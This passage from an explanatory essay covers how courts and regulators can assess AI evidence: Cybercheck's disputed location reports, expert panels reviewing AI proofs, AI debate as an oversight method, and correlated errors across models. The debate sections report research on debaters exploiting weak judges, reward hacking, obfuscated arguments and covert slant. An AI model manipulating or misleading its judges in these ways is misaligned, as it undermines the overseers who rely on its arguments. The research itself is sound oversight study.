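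Global Intelligence, the Canadian company that made Cybercheck, disclosed much less. It sold the system to American police departments, claiming that it could use public information on the internet to work out where a person had been. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) describes a case in Akron, Ohio, in which a police employee allegedly entered 20 August 2020 as the date of a shooting that took place on 2 August. Cybercheck placed the suspect, Phillip Mendoza, at the scene on the wrong day, with a stated accuracy of 93.13%. A second report gave the correct date but was otherwise identical, including the time of day and the accuracy figure. The company stood by both reports.

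Mendoza's lawyer could raise this problem without knowing anything about the algorithms. If Cybercheck would produce the same report for any date, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 for where Mendoza was on 2 August, which means it is no evidence either way. Experts can test for this deliberately by changing the input and checking whether the finding changes. The manufacturer's toxicologist could ask the AI system to analyse the additive again with the dose figures shuffled at random. If it still reported the same harm with the same confidence, the doses had probably played no part in the finding.

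Other checks on Cybercheck stalled because there was little to examine. Its founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the system did not record where it found its data, how it connected them or how it calculated its accuracy figures. According to Mendoza's lawyer, experts in a separate case saw only a couple of hundred lines of code for searching public websites, although Mosher had testified that the system had about a million lines and more than 700 algorithms. Mosher also testified that only one of roughly 2,900 location searches was wrong, but no one could check this. Police forces in several states told Wired or each other that they had received false or unverifiable leads, although a force in Colorado found Cybercheck useful in two of five cases.

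Mosher's credentials were easier to test. According to a 2024 NBC News article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Mosher told one court that the University of Saskatchewan had peer-reviewed the software, but the university said it had not. In Colorado, he claimed to have testified in two Canadian cases, but when a defence investigator called, Canadian prosecutors said he had testified in neither. Colorado prosecutors later dropped the charges without giving a reason in their filing.

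Courts treated Cybercheck inconsistently. A New York judge excluded its evidence in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted, and an Ohio judge excluded it after Mosher refused to disclose the method. Akron prosecutors withdrew it from four cases, including Mendoza's, where they did so two days before a hearing on whether to admit it. But Wired also found two Ohio murder trials in which the defence never challenged the reports. Both ended in convictions, which an appeals court upheld. In September 2024 an Ohio appeals court ruled that a trial judge had been wrong to exclude Cybercheck reports, for reasons unrelated to whether the system worked.

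The exclusions of Cybercheck reports show only that courts can refuse evidence from a party that will not let anyone test it. Withdrawing or excluding a report did not establish that the suspect was innocent. Mendoza pleaded guilty, and a Texas jury convicted another man after prosecutors gave up on using a report against him.

### Why reading the code says little about a neural network

TrueAllele works by statistical rules that people chose and wrote down, so a patient expert can compare the code with the published method. Programmers also write the code that runs a neural network, but the network's behaviour comes mainly from numbers called *weights*, which a training process automatically adjusts to fit examples.

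Suppose a toy version has only two weights. Its code multiplies one measurement by the first weight and another by the second, adds the results, and reports "harmful" if the total is above zero. For an additive with measurements of 3 and 1, weights of 2 and −1 give a total of 5, so the code reports "harmful". Weights of −1 and 2 give −1, so it reports "harmless". The code is the same in both cases, so someone who read only the code could not tell which answer to expect.

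An expert could inspect every weight in a network that had only two, but large networks have billions, and no individual weight is labelled with a meaning such as "liver damage". Researchers can find some of the patterns inside a network, but their methods do not yet produce an explanation that a toxicologist could check. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an automated system to account.

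The code around a network may still show that the developer converted units incorrectly, replaced missing measurements with zeros or let test cases get into the training data. For an AI finding, the other records in the *Pickett* order may be more useful than the source code, because undisclosed choices tend to appear in bug reports and change logs. Often the most useful request is for permission to run the system, together with a copy of the exact version that produced the finding.

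### Two expert panels in November 2026

A review panel usually has no opposing sides. Its members decide together what to examine and publish a joint opinion. Two panels worked this way in November 2026 on AI results that almost nobody could have assessed alone.

Anthropic's results concerned lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. The main result was a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November, 14 days after Anthropic shared the results with several of the group's members. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes CIRG as a newly formed panel of 21 experts.

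The panel concentrated on how much computation the attack would need against the standards in use. It would need vastly more than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Even against the smallest versions, the attack would need well over 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

The new attack can be a real advance and still require so much computation because it improves on what cryptographers expected only as the blocks that make up the underlying problem get larger. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size at 256 and gain security by adding more blocks. CIRG therefore narrowed the finding's scope without rejecting it, much as a toxicologist might show that an additive causes harm only at doses higher than people consume.

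CIRG leaves open whether the method will become a practical attack. It expects improvements soon, and advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can and make their systems easy to change. It also discloses that it used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would need, so the check was not purely human. The statement does not name the panel's members, so a reader with only the statement could not apply Goldman's test of interests to them.

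The panel's conclusion was also convenient for everyone. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said its results posed no real-world risk to today's security. CIRG never had to tell a company that its most important claim was wrong, so its statement is no evidence of how such a panel would perform if it had to.

The other panel examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (Antipov, 2026) describes it as a proof that nobody can fully work out. The panel's five specialists were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and the chair, David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force. Jaffe had co-written the official description of the prize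 problem to which the proof contributes.

The proof discussed in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) came with Lean code, so a computer could confirm the deductions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues did not try to follow every step. They reported that, as of 3 November, they were checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones and that the code agreed with the written account. In a further statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues said the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

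The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. No proof checker could have found that problem. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction relies on.

The review took about a month from OpenAI's announcement on 26 October, and for part of that time nobody outside the committee could examine the proof. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that mathematicians pressed the committee to publish, and that the committee planned to release the Lean version before the 1,147 pages of written proof. The committee defended a short delay because the proof could then appear with an account of its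 defects. But it decided that a group should not set the rules it applies to others, and on 25 November it released all its remaining material, marked as unassessed.

A regulator would face the same choice with the additive finding. If it gives the data to a panel and withholds them from the manufacturer, the review may be calmer, but the party with the strongest motive to find a mistake cannot look for one. The panel would also have a harder job than the experts who reviewed the two AI companies' results. Both companies supplied machine-checked proofs, so those experts could concentrate on what the results meant. The additive panel would have to assess the evidence as well, and the breast implant panel's two years may be a better guide to how long that takes.

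### When the experts are wrong

Experts can also reject true findings, and a test of AI systems in theoretical physics produced a clear example. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Each answer was a number or could be converted to one, so that grading would not depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning.

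OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to score in the high eighties. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes Suvrat Raju, one of the researchers, as saying that when the team looked into the apparent mistakes, the AI systems, especially Astra, kept rejecting the supplied answers as wrong. The team went back to the specialists, several of whom found subtle errors deep in their own calculations. After they corrected these, Astra had 49 of the 50 right. The remaining problem, which no system solved, required an equation that would produce a given curve, and its intended solution involved a play on the question's wording.

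If the first score was 44 out of 50, the experts had rejected six of Astra's answers, five of which were correct. Most of these rejections were mistaken because Astra gave hardly any incorrect answers, not because the experts were especially careless. They would have mistakenly rejected about 10% of its correct answers. If the same experts had graded 50 answers from a system that was right only half the time, they would have rejected 25 wrong answers and two or three right ones, so about 91% of their rejections would have been justified. An expert's objection is therefore weaker evidence against a system that is rarely wrong, even if the expert is just as competent.

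Other benchmarks had similar faults. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit in which physicists at Yale re-graded leading physics tests. An earlier OpenAI model had published scores of 32% on one test and 47% on another. The physicists found broken evaluations and concluded that the best models were close to the maximum score on these tests.

Expertise still helps catch mistakes by the weaker systems in TheoPhysEval. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 of the problems and GLM 5.3 only 21, and Chandra and colleagues note that some of the mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. For example, both systems applied formulas that hold in five dimensions to a problem in four. A physicist could spot this use outside the tested range without checking any of the arithmetic that followed.

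The episode also suggests that when an expert disagrees with an AI system in a hearing, the court or regulator could show the expert the system's answer and ask them to redo the work before giving the objection any weight. Redoing the work corrected the physics scores because the specialists had calculations to check. A toxicologist who objects to the additive finding may have only a judgment that the result is implausible, and repeating a judgment is much less likely to expose a mistake in it.

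## Can a lay judge reach the truth by hearing two AI systems argue?

No toxicologist can retrace how the AI system reached its conclusion about the additive, but another AI system might be able to find mistakes in it. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either of them, and the judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. A court or agency would use debate to settle a single dispute, but would depend on the same central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

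### Twenty steps through a ledger

Suppose two parties dispute the total of a ledger with 1,048,576 entries. The proponent's AI system puts it at £80 million, and the opponent's system disagrees. At five seconds an entry, the judge would need about 36 working weeks to add them all up. A debate could go like this:

1. The proponent's system gives a total for each half of the ledger, say £50 million and £30 million. The judge confirms that these add up to £80 million.
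2. If £80 million is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. The opponent's system names the half it disputes.
3. The proponent's system splits that half in two and gives a total for each part. The judge checks the addition again, and the opponent's system again names the part it disputes.
4. After 20 splits, one entry remains, and the judge compares it with the invoice.

The judge has done 20 additions and read one invoice. If the invoice shows a different amount from the last entry, the proponent loses. If the £80 million was right, the proponent's system can give the true total at every stage, and the last entry will match its invoice whichever halves the opponent's system names. If only one entry were wrong, a judge who read 1,000 invoices chosen at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

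The procedure works only if the opponent's system can calculate the true total of each part. If it had to guess which half to dispute at each step, it would find a single wrong entry about once in a million debates. The judge also needs an invoice that neither side could have forged. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. The finding about the merger's effect on prices has the same problem.

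### What the theory proves, and about whom

Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count prime numbers, and prove a much more general result. If both debaters argue perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. Without the debate, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a short proof that the judge can check. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough.

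*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In this version, one system writes out its whole argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Each side can also cross-examine separate copies of the other system. A copy that has not seen the rest of the debate cannot adjust its answers to fit, so a made-up argument tends to produce contradictions. The number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the argument.

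Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One system leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the other system objects, raters assess that study alone, and the first system wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. An agency could settle an argument about one of the additive studies the same way.

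The number of ratings needed can be very large even if it does not grow. Even when the conclusion is no more sensitive to error than the individual judgments are, the protocol as written requires a poll precise enough to detect a gap of a sixth of a percentage point, which takes about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. An agency would presumably ask a few dozen people instead and give up the formal guarantee.

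The proofs also assume that a person with enough patience could have checked the whole argument, and that the debating systems can predict human judgments accurately. They allow individual judgments to vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. If most raters believe that natural chemicals are safer than synthetic ones, asking more raters will not correct the mistake.

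### When neither side can find the flaw

In the ledger dispute, the opponent's system could find the error. In other disputes, a system can tell that a conclusion is false but not which step of the argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this kind of argument an *obfuscated argument*. They describe debates between people on physics questions in which a dishonest debater could often build one.

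For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose one system argues that such a number is prime because neither the lower nor the upper half of the range of possible factors contains one. The opposing system can tell that one of these claims must be false. To expose it, the system must pick the half that contains a factor, then the correct half of that half, and so on until the range is small enough to check. Picking correctly every time would require finding a factor, and nobody knows a quick way to do that. If the system guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor, and the false side will win.

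The judge cannot side with every opponent who claims there is a hidden flaw, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano found no way for the judge to tell the two situations apart, since almost every step in a flawed argument can be correct. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 50 at random will find nothing wrong 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

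*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing the opposing system's task. That system now gives a probability that each step is true, and no longer has to find the flaw. The proponent's system, the "prover", then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and both systems can tell that one is false but not which. The opposing system, the "estimator", gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true and rejects the conclusion. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and scores points according to how wrong it is. The step it picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing, and the false argument fails even though nobody found its flaw.

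The disadvantage is that true arguments can also fail if slight doubts about individual steps would overturn the conclusion. (The first version of the main theorem misdefined this condition, and a later revision corrected it.) *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains the condition with an example that fits the additive well. Suppose there are 99 studies and everyone agrees to accept what most of them show.

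If the proponent's system reports that 66 of the 99 show harm, and in truth most do not, then it must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. One random pick from the 66 gives the opposing system about a 26% chance of exposing an error, and ten random picks would miss every error about 4% of the time. If the proponent's system reports that 50 of the 99 show harm, a single error could reverse the majority, and the opposing system might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let the opposing system object that the argument is too fragile. This objection wins the debate even when the proponent's system has correctly reported 50 out of 99.

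The number of debates needed rises quickly if each study breaks down into smaller claims that the parties also dispute. With three levels and a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each, a single debate has a 1-in-64 chance of exposing the error. An agency would need about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching it. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do much better if its only information about human judgment comes from asking people for judgments.

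All of these methods need an argument that the systems can divide into steps. Barnes and Christiano say that debate mainly verifies knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, rather than knowledge that comes from generalising over data. If the additive finding rests on 99 studies, the two systems can argue about each one. But if it rests on a pattern that nobody can describe, drawn from thousands of chemicals, they may have no smaller claims to argue about.

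### How accurate are people who judge AI debates?

Few experiments have used human judges, and their results are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One pair concerned whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants recruited online chose the statement they thought was true, read the debate and chose again.

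Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgments across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The initial figure was low partly because about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. In another experiment, accuracy did not improve when people exchanged messages with a single AI advocate, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

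Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied debate about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs and half with sceptical ones, to assess 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over each claim, citing sources, and the judges could question both. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

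| Study | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate, individual judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

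An accuracy of 57.6% is far too low for deciding legal cases. A court that relied on such judgments alone would get about 42 in every 100 disputes wrong. The figure is far below the standard for a criminal conviction. It is nominally above the 50% that a civil claim has to pass, but it is consistent with 53 right answers out of 92, and a sample that small cannot rule out that the judges were guessing. There is stronger evidence that debate improved the judges' answers than that it made them reliable.

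Suppose judges are equally accurate on true and false claims, and their mistakes are unrelated to those of the system that produced the finding. A verdict from a judge who is right 57.6% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. If that judge decides that the additive is harmful, the probability of harm rises from 67% to 73%. If the judge decides that it is harmless, the probability falls to 60%. With the 70.1% accuracy that Rahman and colleagues found, the ratio is about 2.3, and the probability rises to 82% or falls to 46%. A verdict with that accuracy is only slightly more informative than one round of the test with the coloured balls.

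Real disputes may also be harder than these tests. To score the judges, the researchers had to use questions they already had answers to, so the system arguing for the truth could often draw on established facts, which a system arguing about the additive could not do. Carro and colleagues also wrote their own statements and did not have outside experts verify them.

Groups of judges did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a simple majority vote. In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate with each other before answering again, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. A court with several lay judges might therefore do better to collect their answers before they talk. Confidence was a useful but limited signal,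 since judgments made with a confidence of 75 or more out of 100 were right only 74% of the time.

An agency might prefer a cheap AI judge, but AI judges had mixed results in the same study. Reading the debates raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

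*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests a reason for such differences. In its experiments, one AI system proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, another criticised the answer and a weaker one judged it. Criticism helped in three of the five combinations tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge treated its objections as testimony to summarise. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but a human judge could easily make the same mistake of summarising objections instead of checking them when an opponent sounds expert.

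### Persuasion, exploitation and slant

AI systems can already change people's minds more effectively than the best human debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares an AI system with 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and were paid to research them. Their conversations moved people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI system's moved them by 4.6 points more. A judge persuaded by such a system might be responding to its skill at arguing rather than to the evidence.

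The usual reply is that a debate puts an equally skilled system on the other side. The COVID-19 study partly supports this. Only 49% of judges who started with the right answer kept it when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned a right answer in 23% of their sessions with a single adviser but in only 9% of their debates. For sceptical judges, the advantage of debate over a single adviser was too small to rule out chance.

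However, two equally skilled systems do not have an equal chance of winning. Irving and colleagues worried that if one system opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, no reply may be enough to change the judge's mind. The side with the more familiar story could then win. Such a judge would be least reliable on surprising findings, which are often the ones people most want to contest.

A system trained by debating can also learn what persuades a particular kind of judge, even if it has nothing to do with the truth. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training in which a weaker AI system judged stronger ones, and calls exploiting the judge "the default outcome" unless the rules restrict the debaters. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this exploitation in these experiments, but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. A tight limit would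 do no harm in the ledger debate, where each move takes a sentence, but explaining why a statistical adjustment hides liver disease might take several pages.

A court would not train the systems itself, but a company that often appears before the same agency could train its own system against simulated officials, which an individual consumer could not do. Word limits would reduce the company's advantage, and so would having the agency choose both systems.

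Another response is to make the exchange less of a contest. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the two systems change their answers and told them to look for exactly where they disagreed, much as expert witnesses in Australia do when they write a joint statement. AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. Jiang and colleagues assume that both systems are broadly honest, but a system that a manufacturer had trained to win might never concede a point.

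A debate that ends in the right verdict can still mislead the judge about something else. A debater often has several ways to win, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that the debater can choose among them to convey information about a question outside the debate. In the additive case, the proponent's system might keep choosing accurate examples that make the manufacturer look careless. The judge could correctly find the additive harmful and then award higher damages because of an impression the manufacturer never had a chance to answer.

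In the model, each choice can be too small to affect who wins, while the information builds up over many rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the opposing system look for a consistent slant across rounds as well as errors in single statements. This leaves less room for slant but doesn't eliminate it, and it gives the judge more work. Nobody has tested either the problem or the remedy on human judges in this form. Courts already face a similar problem with human lawyers, and one of their remedies, having a different judge decide the damages, would also apply here.

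### What a court or agency would need

The two systems would have to be equally capable, with the same data and computing budget. In the additive case, the agency could supply both systems, so the result would not depend on what the consumer or the manufacturer could afford. It could also hold the debate twice before different judges, with the systems swapping sides. If the same system won both times, at least one verdict would be wrong, and the agency would know that the judges might be responding to the advocate. Two copies of one model would be well matched but might overlook the same flaw.

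A full debate may not always be necessary. Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique gave AI judges most of the benefit of a debate, and that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If human judges respond the same way, an agency could ask one capable system to criticise the finding and spend the time saved checking the criticisms.

The question would also have to be precise enough that the two answers could not both be true. Because "harmful" can mean several things, the systems could more usefully debate whether eating 20 milligrams a day raises the rate of diagnosed liver disease. The parties would need to agree in advance which sources can settle a point, such as laboratory notebooks or hospital records, because the debate must end in something the judge can check. The judge should also be free to decide that the debate has settled nothing. Irving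 and colleagues want judges to reward a system that admits it doesn't know and can justify saying so, since otherwise one side will win even when the question is too hard to answer.

Finally, an appeal court could not review a debate without a full record of it. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), pairs of AI judges debated which of two answers was better, and some pairs' measured accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But the software saved only the verdicts, not the full responses. When it could not read a judge's first response, it recorded a vote for answer A, and when it could not read a later one, it repeated the previous verdict. Without rerunning the experiment, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the debate and how much from these substituted verdicts.

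In the additive case, the record would need to include the exact version of each system, its instructions, every message, and the answers that separate copies gave under cross-examination. It would also need to include every debate the agency ran, because an agency that held ten debates and reported only the one it liked would repeat what the developer did when it ran 20 analyses and submitted one.

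## How much is a second opinion from another AI system worth?

A court or regulator that does not want to stage a debate could ask another company's AI system whether the additive is harmful. If the second system agrees with the first, most people would find the result much more convincing. Their agreement should count for less if the two systems tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the second system is as accurate as the first, reporting 90% of harmful additives and 5% of harmless ones as harmful. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, the second will confirm 81 of the first system's 90 true reports of harm and about two of its 45 false ones. About 97% of the additives that both systems report as harmful will then be harmful.

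Now suppose the second system repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms. This figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for additives. The second system still confirms 81 true reports, but it also confirms 27 false ones, so only 75% of the additives that both systems report as harmful are actually harmful. The second system is as accurate as before, but the likelihood ratio of its agreement has dropped from 18 to 1.5.

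| Second system | Probability of harm if it reports "harmful" | Probability of harm if it reports "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 97% | 17% |
| Repeats 60% of the first system's false alarms | 75% | 33% |
| Always gives the same answer as the first | 67% | Never happens |

Shared mistakes weaken agreement as evidence much more than they weaken disagreement. In the middle row, a second "harmful" verdict multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5, while a "harmless" verdict divides them by 4. The manufacturer would therefore gain more from a second system that disagreed than the consumer would from one that agreed.

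### The effective number of opinions

Errors are *correlated* when different systems tend to make them on the same cases. A formula from survey statistics uses the correlation to estimate how many fully independent opinions a panel is worth:

effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of systems and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the systems always err together. The formula comes from averaging the systems' estimates. If *n* estimates have unrelated errors of equal variance (a measure of their spread), the variance of their average is the individual variance divided by *n*. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The effective number is the number of systems with unrelated errors whose average would have the same variance.

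As a panel grows, its effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand systems are worth less than two independent ones. In the additive example, if a second system repeats 60% of the first's false alarms, their errors on harmless additives correlate at about 0.58, and the two opinions together are worth about 1.3 independent ones.

The effective number measures the systems' independence, not their accuracy. Nine independent systems that were each right 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions would have an effective number of nine, but their majority verdict would usually be wrong.

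### Nine judges worth two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human readers had chosen it.

The average correlation between the nine models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. Kohli calculates that if their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. The panel's majority verdict was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates.

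Unanimous answers were also much less reliable than they would have been if the models' errors were independent. The nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% under independence, so an agency could not have safely treated nine matching verdicts as near-certain. Unanimity was still a useful signal, because the majority was right on only 63% of the pairs where at least one model disagreed.

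The result was similar on three other tasks, each with 1,000 items.

| Task | Effective number of the nine judges | Panel right | Best single judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, another collection | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier of two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

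The last column slightly understates the value of panels, because nobody can tell which judge is best without knowing the answers. In the main test, the nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, so an institution that picked one at random would expect to do worse than the panel, which was right 72% of the time. A panel offers some protection against choosing a bad judge, even if it is worth far fewer opinions than it has members.

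Some of the 51 "mistakes" may also have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. That cannot explain the whole result, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the human readers agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Human readers were more independent. Kohli estimates that ten of them were equivalent to between four and six independent judges, depending on the task.

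### Other evidence that AI systems share mistakes

The pattern extends well beyond nine models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71. In the smaller collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. In the larger collection, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

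These percentages measure something different from Kohli's correlation. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the additive is harmful, two mistaken systems always give the same answer, so the important figure is how often both are mistaken. Matching wrong answers matter more when the finding is a number. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that two systems could both mistakenly put the highest safe dose at 20 milligrams a day, even though an official might think such a match could hardly be a mistake.

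Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. Faulty answer keys might account for part of the overlap among accurate models, as they did for some of the apparent mistakes in the physics test that OpenAI's Astra took. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and the analysis will count a shared error.

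Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades others. The grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself. A regulator that used one AI system to measure another's error rate could therefore get a figure that was too low or too high, depending on which system was more accurate.

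*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the probability of each event in 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three tended to overestimate the chance that the event would happen. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, but removing the 27% of questions where this seemed likely left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

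Spiro's figure makes the models look more alike than they are. Error here means the gap between the forecast and what happened, so an unforeseeable event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two people who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, a regulator could not remove this shared error by consulting more forecasters.

The other study, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), simulated a prediction market, in which traders bet on answers and the price shows the group's opinion. Ten copies of a small Meta model traded on questions about common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and one copy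 working alone was right 70.2% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A market of 40 copies did no better.

### What makes a second opinion more independent?

Choosing a different model helps more than choosing a different company. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from four different families. Kohli found that the correlation between different models was only slightly higher within a company (about 0.44) than across companies (about 0.39). The three most similar pairs all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

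Changing the instructions did little in Kohli's tests. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the options left the effective number at about 2.2, and telling the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Begin and colleagues had more success when they gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. This cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, but any gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

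Models also become more alike through *preference optimization*, a common stage of training in which developers train a model to favour the kinds of answers that people or other models have rated highly. Begin and colleagues tested a small model and a larger one before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so an agency that asked for the earlier version would get more independent but less accurate answers.

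A low correlation is useful only if the answers are also accurate. Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation to 0.21 by making the models' answers much more random, but accuracy fell to 62%. Completely random answers would reduce it further, but they would give an agency no evidence about whether a finding is correct.

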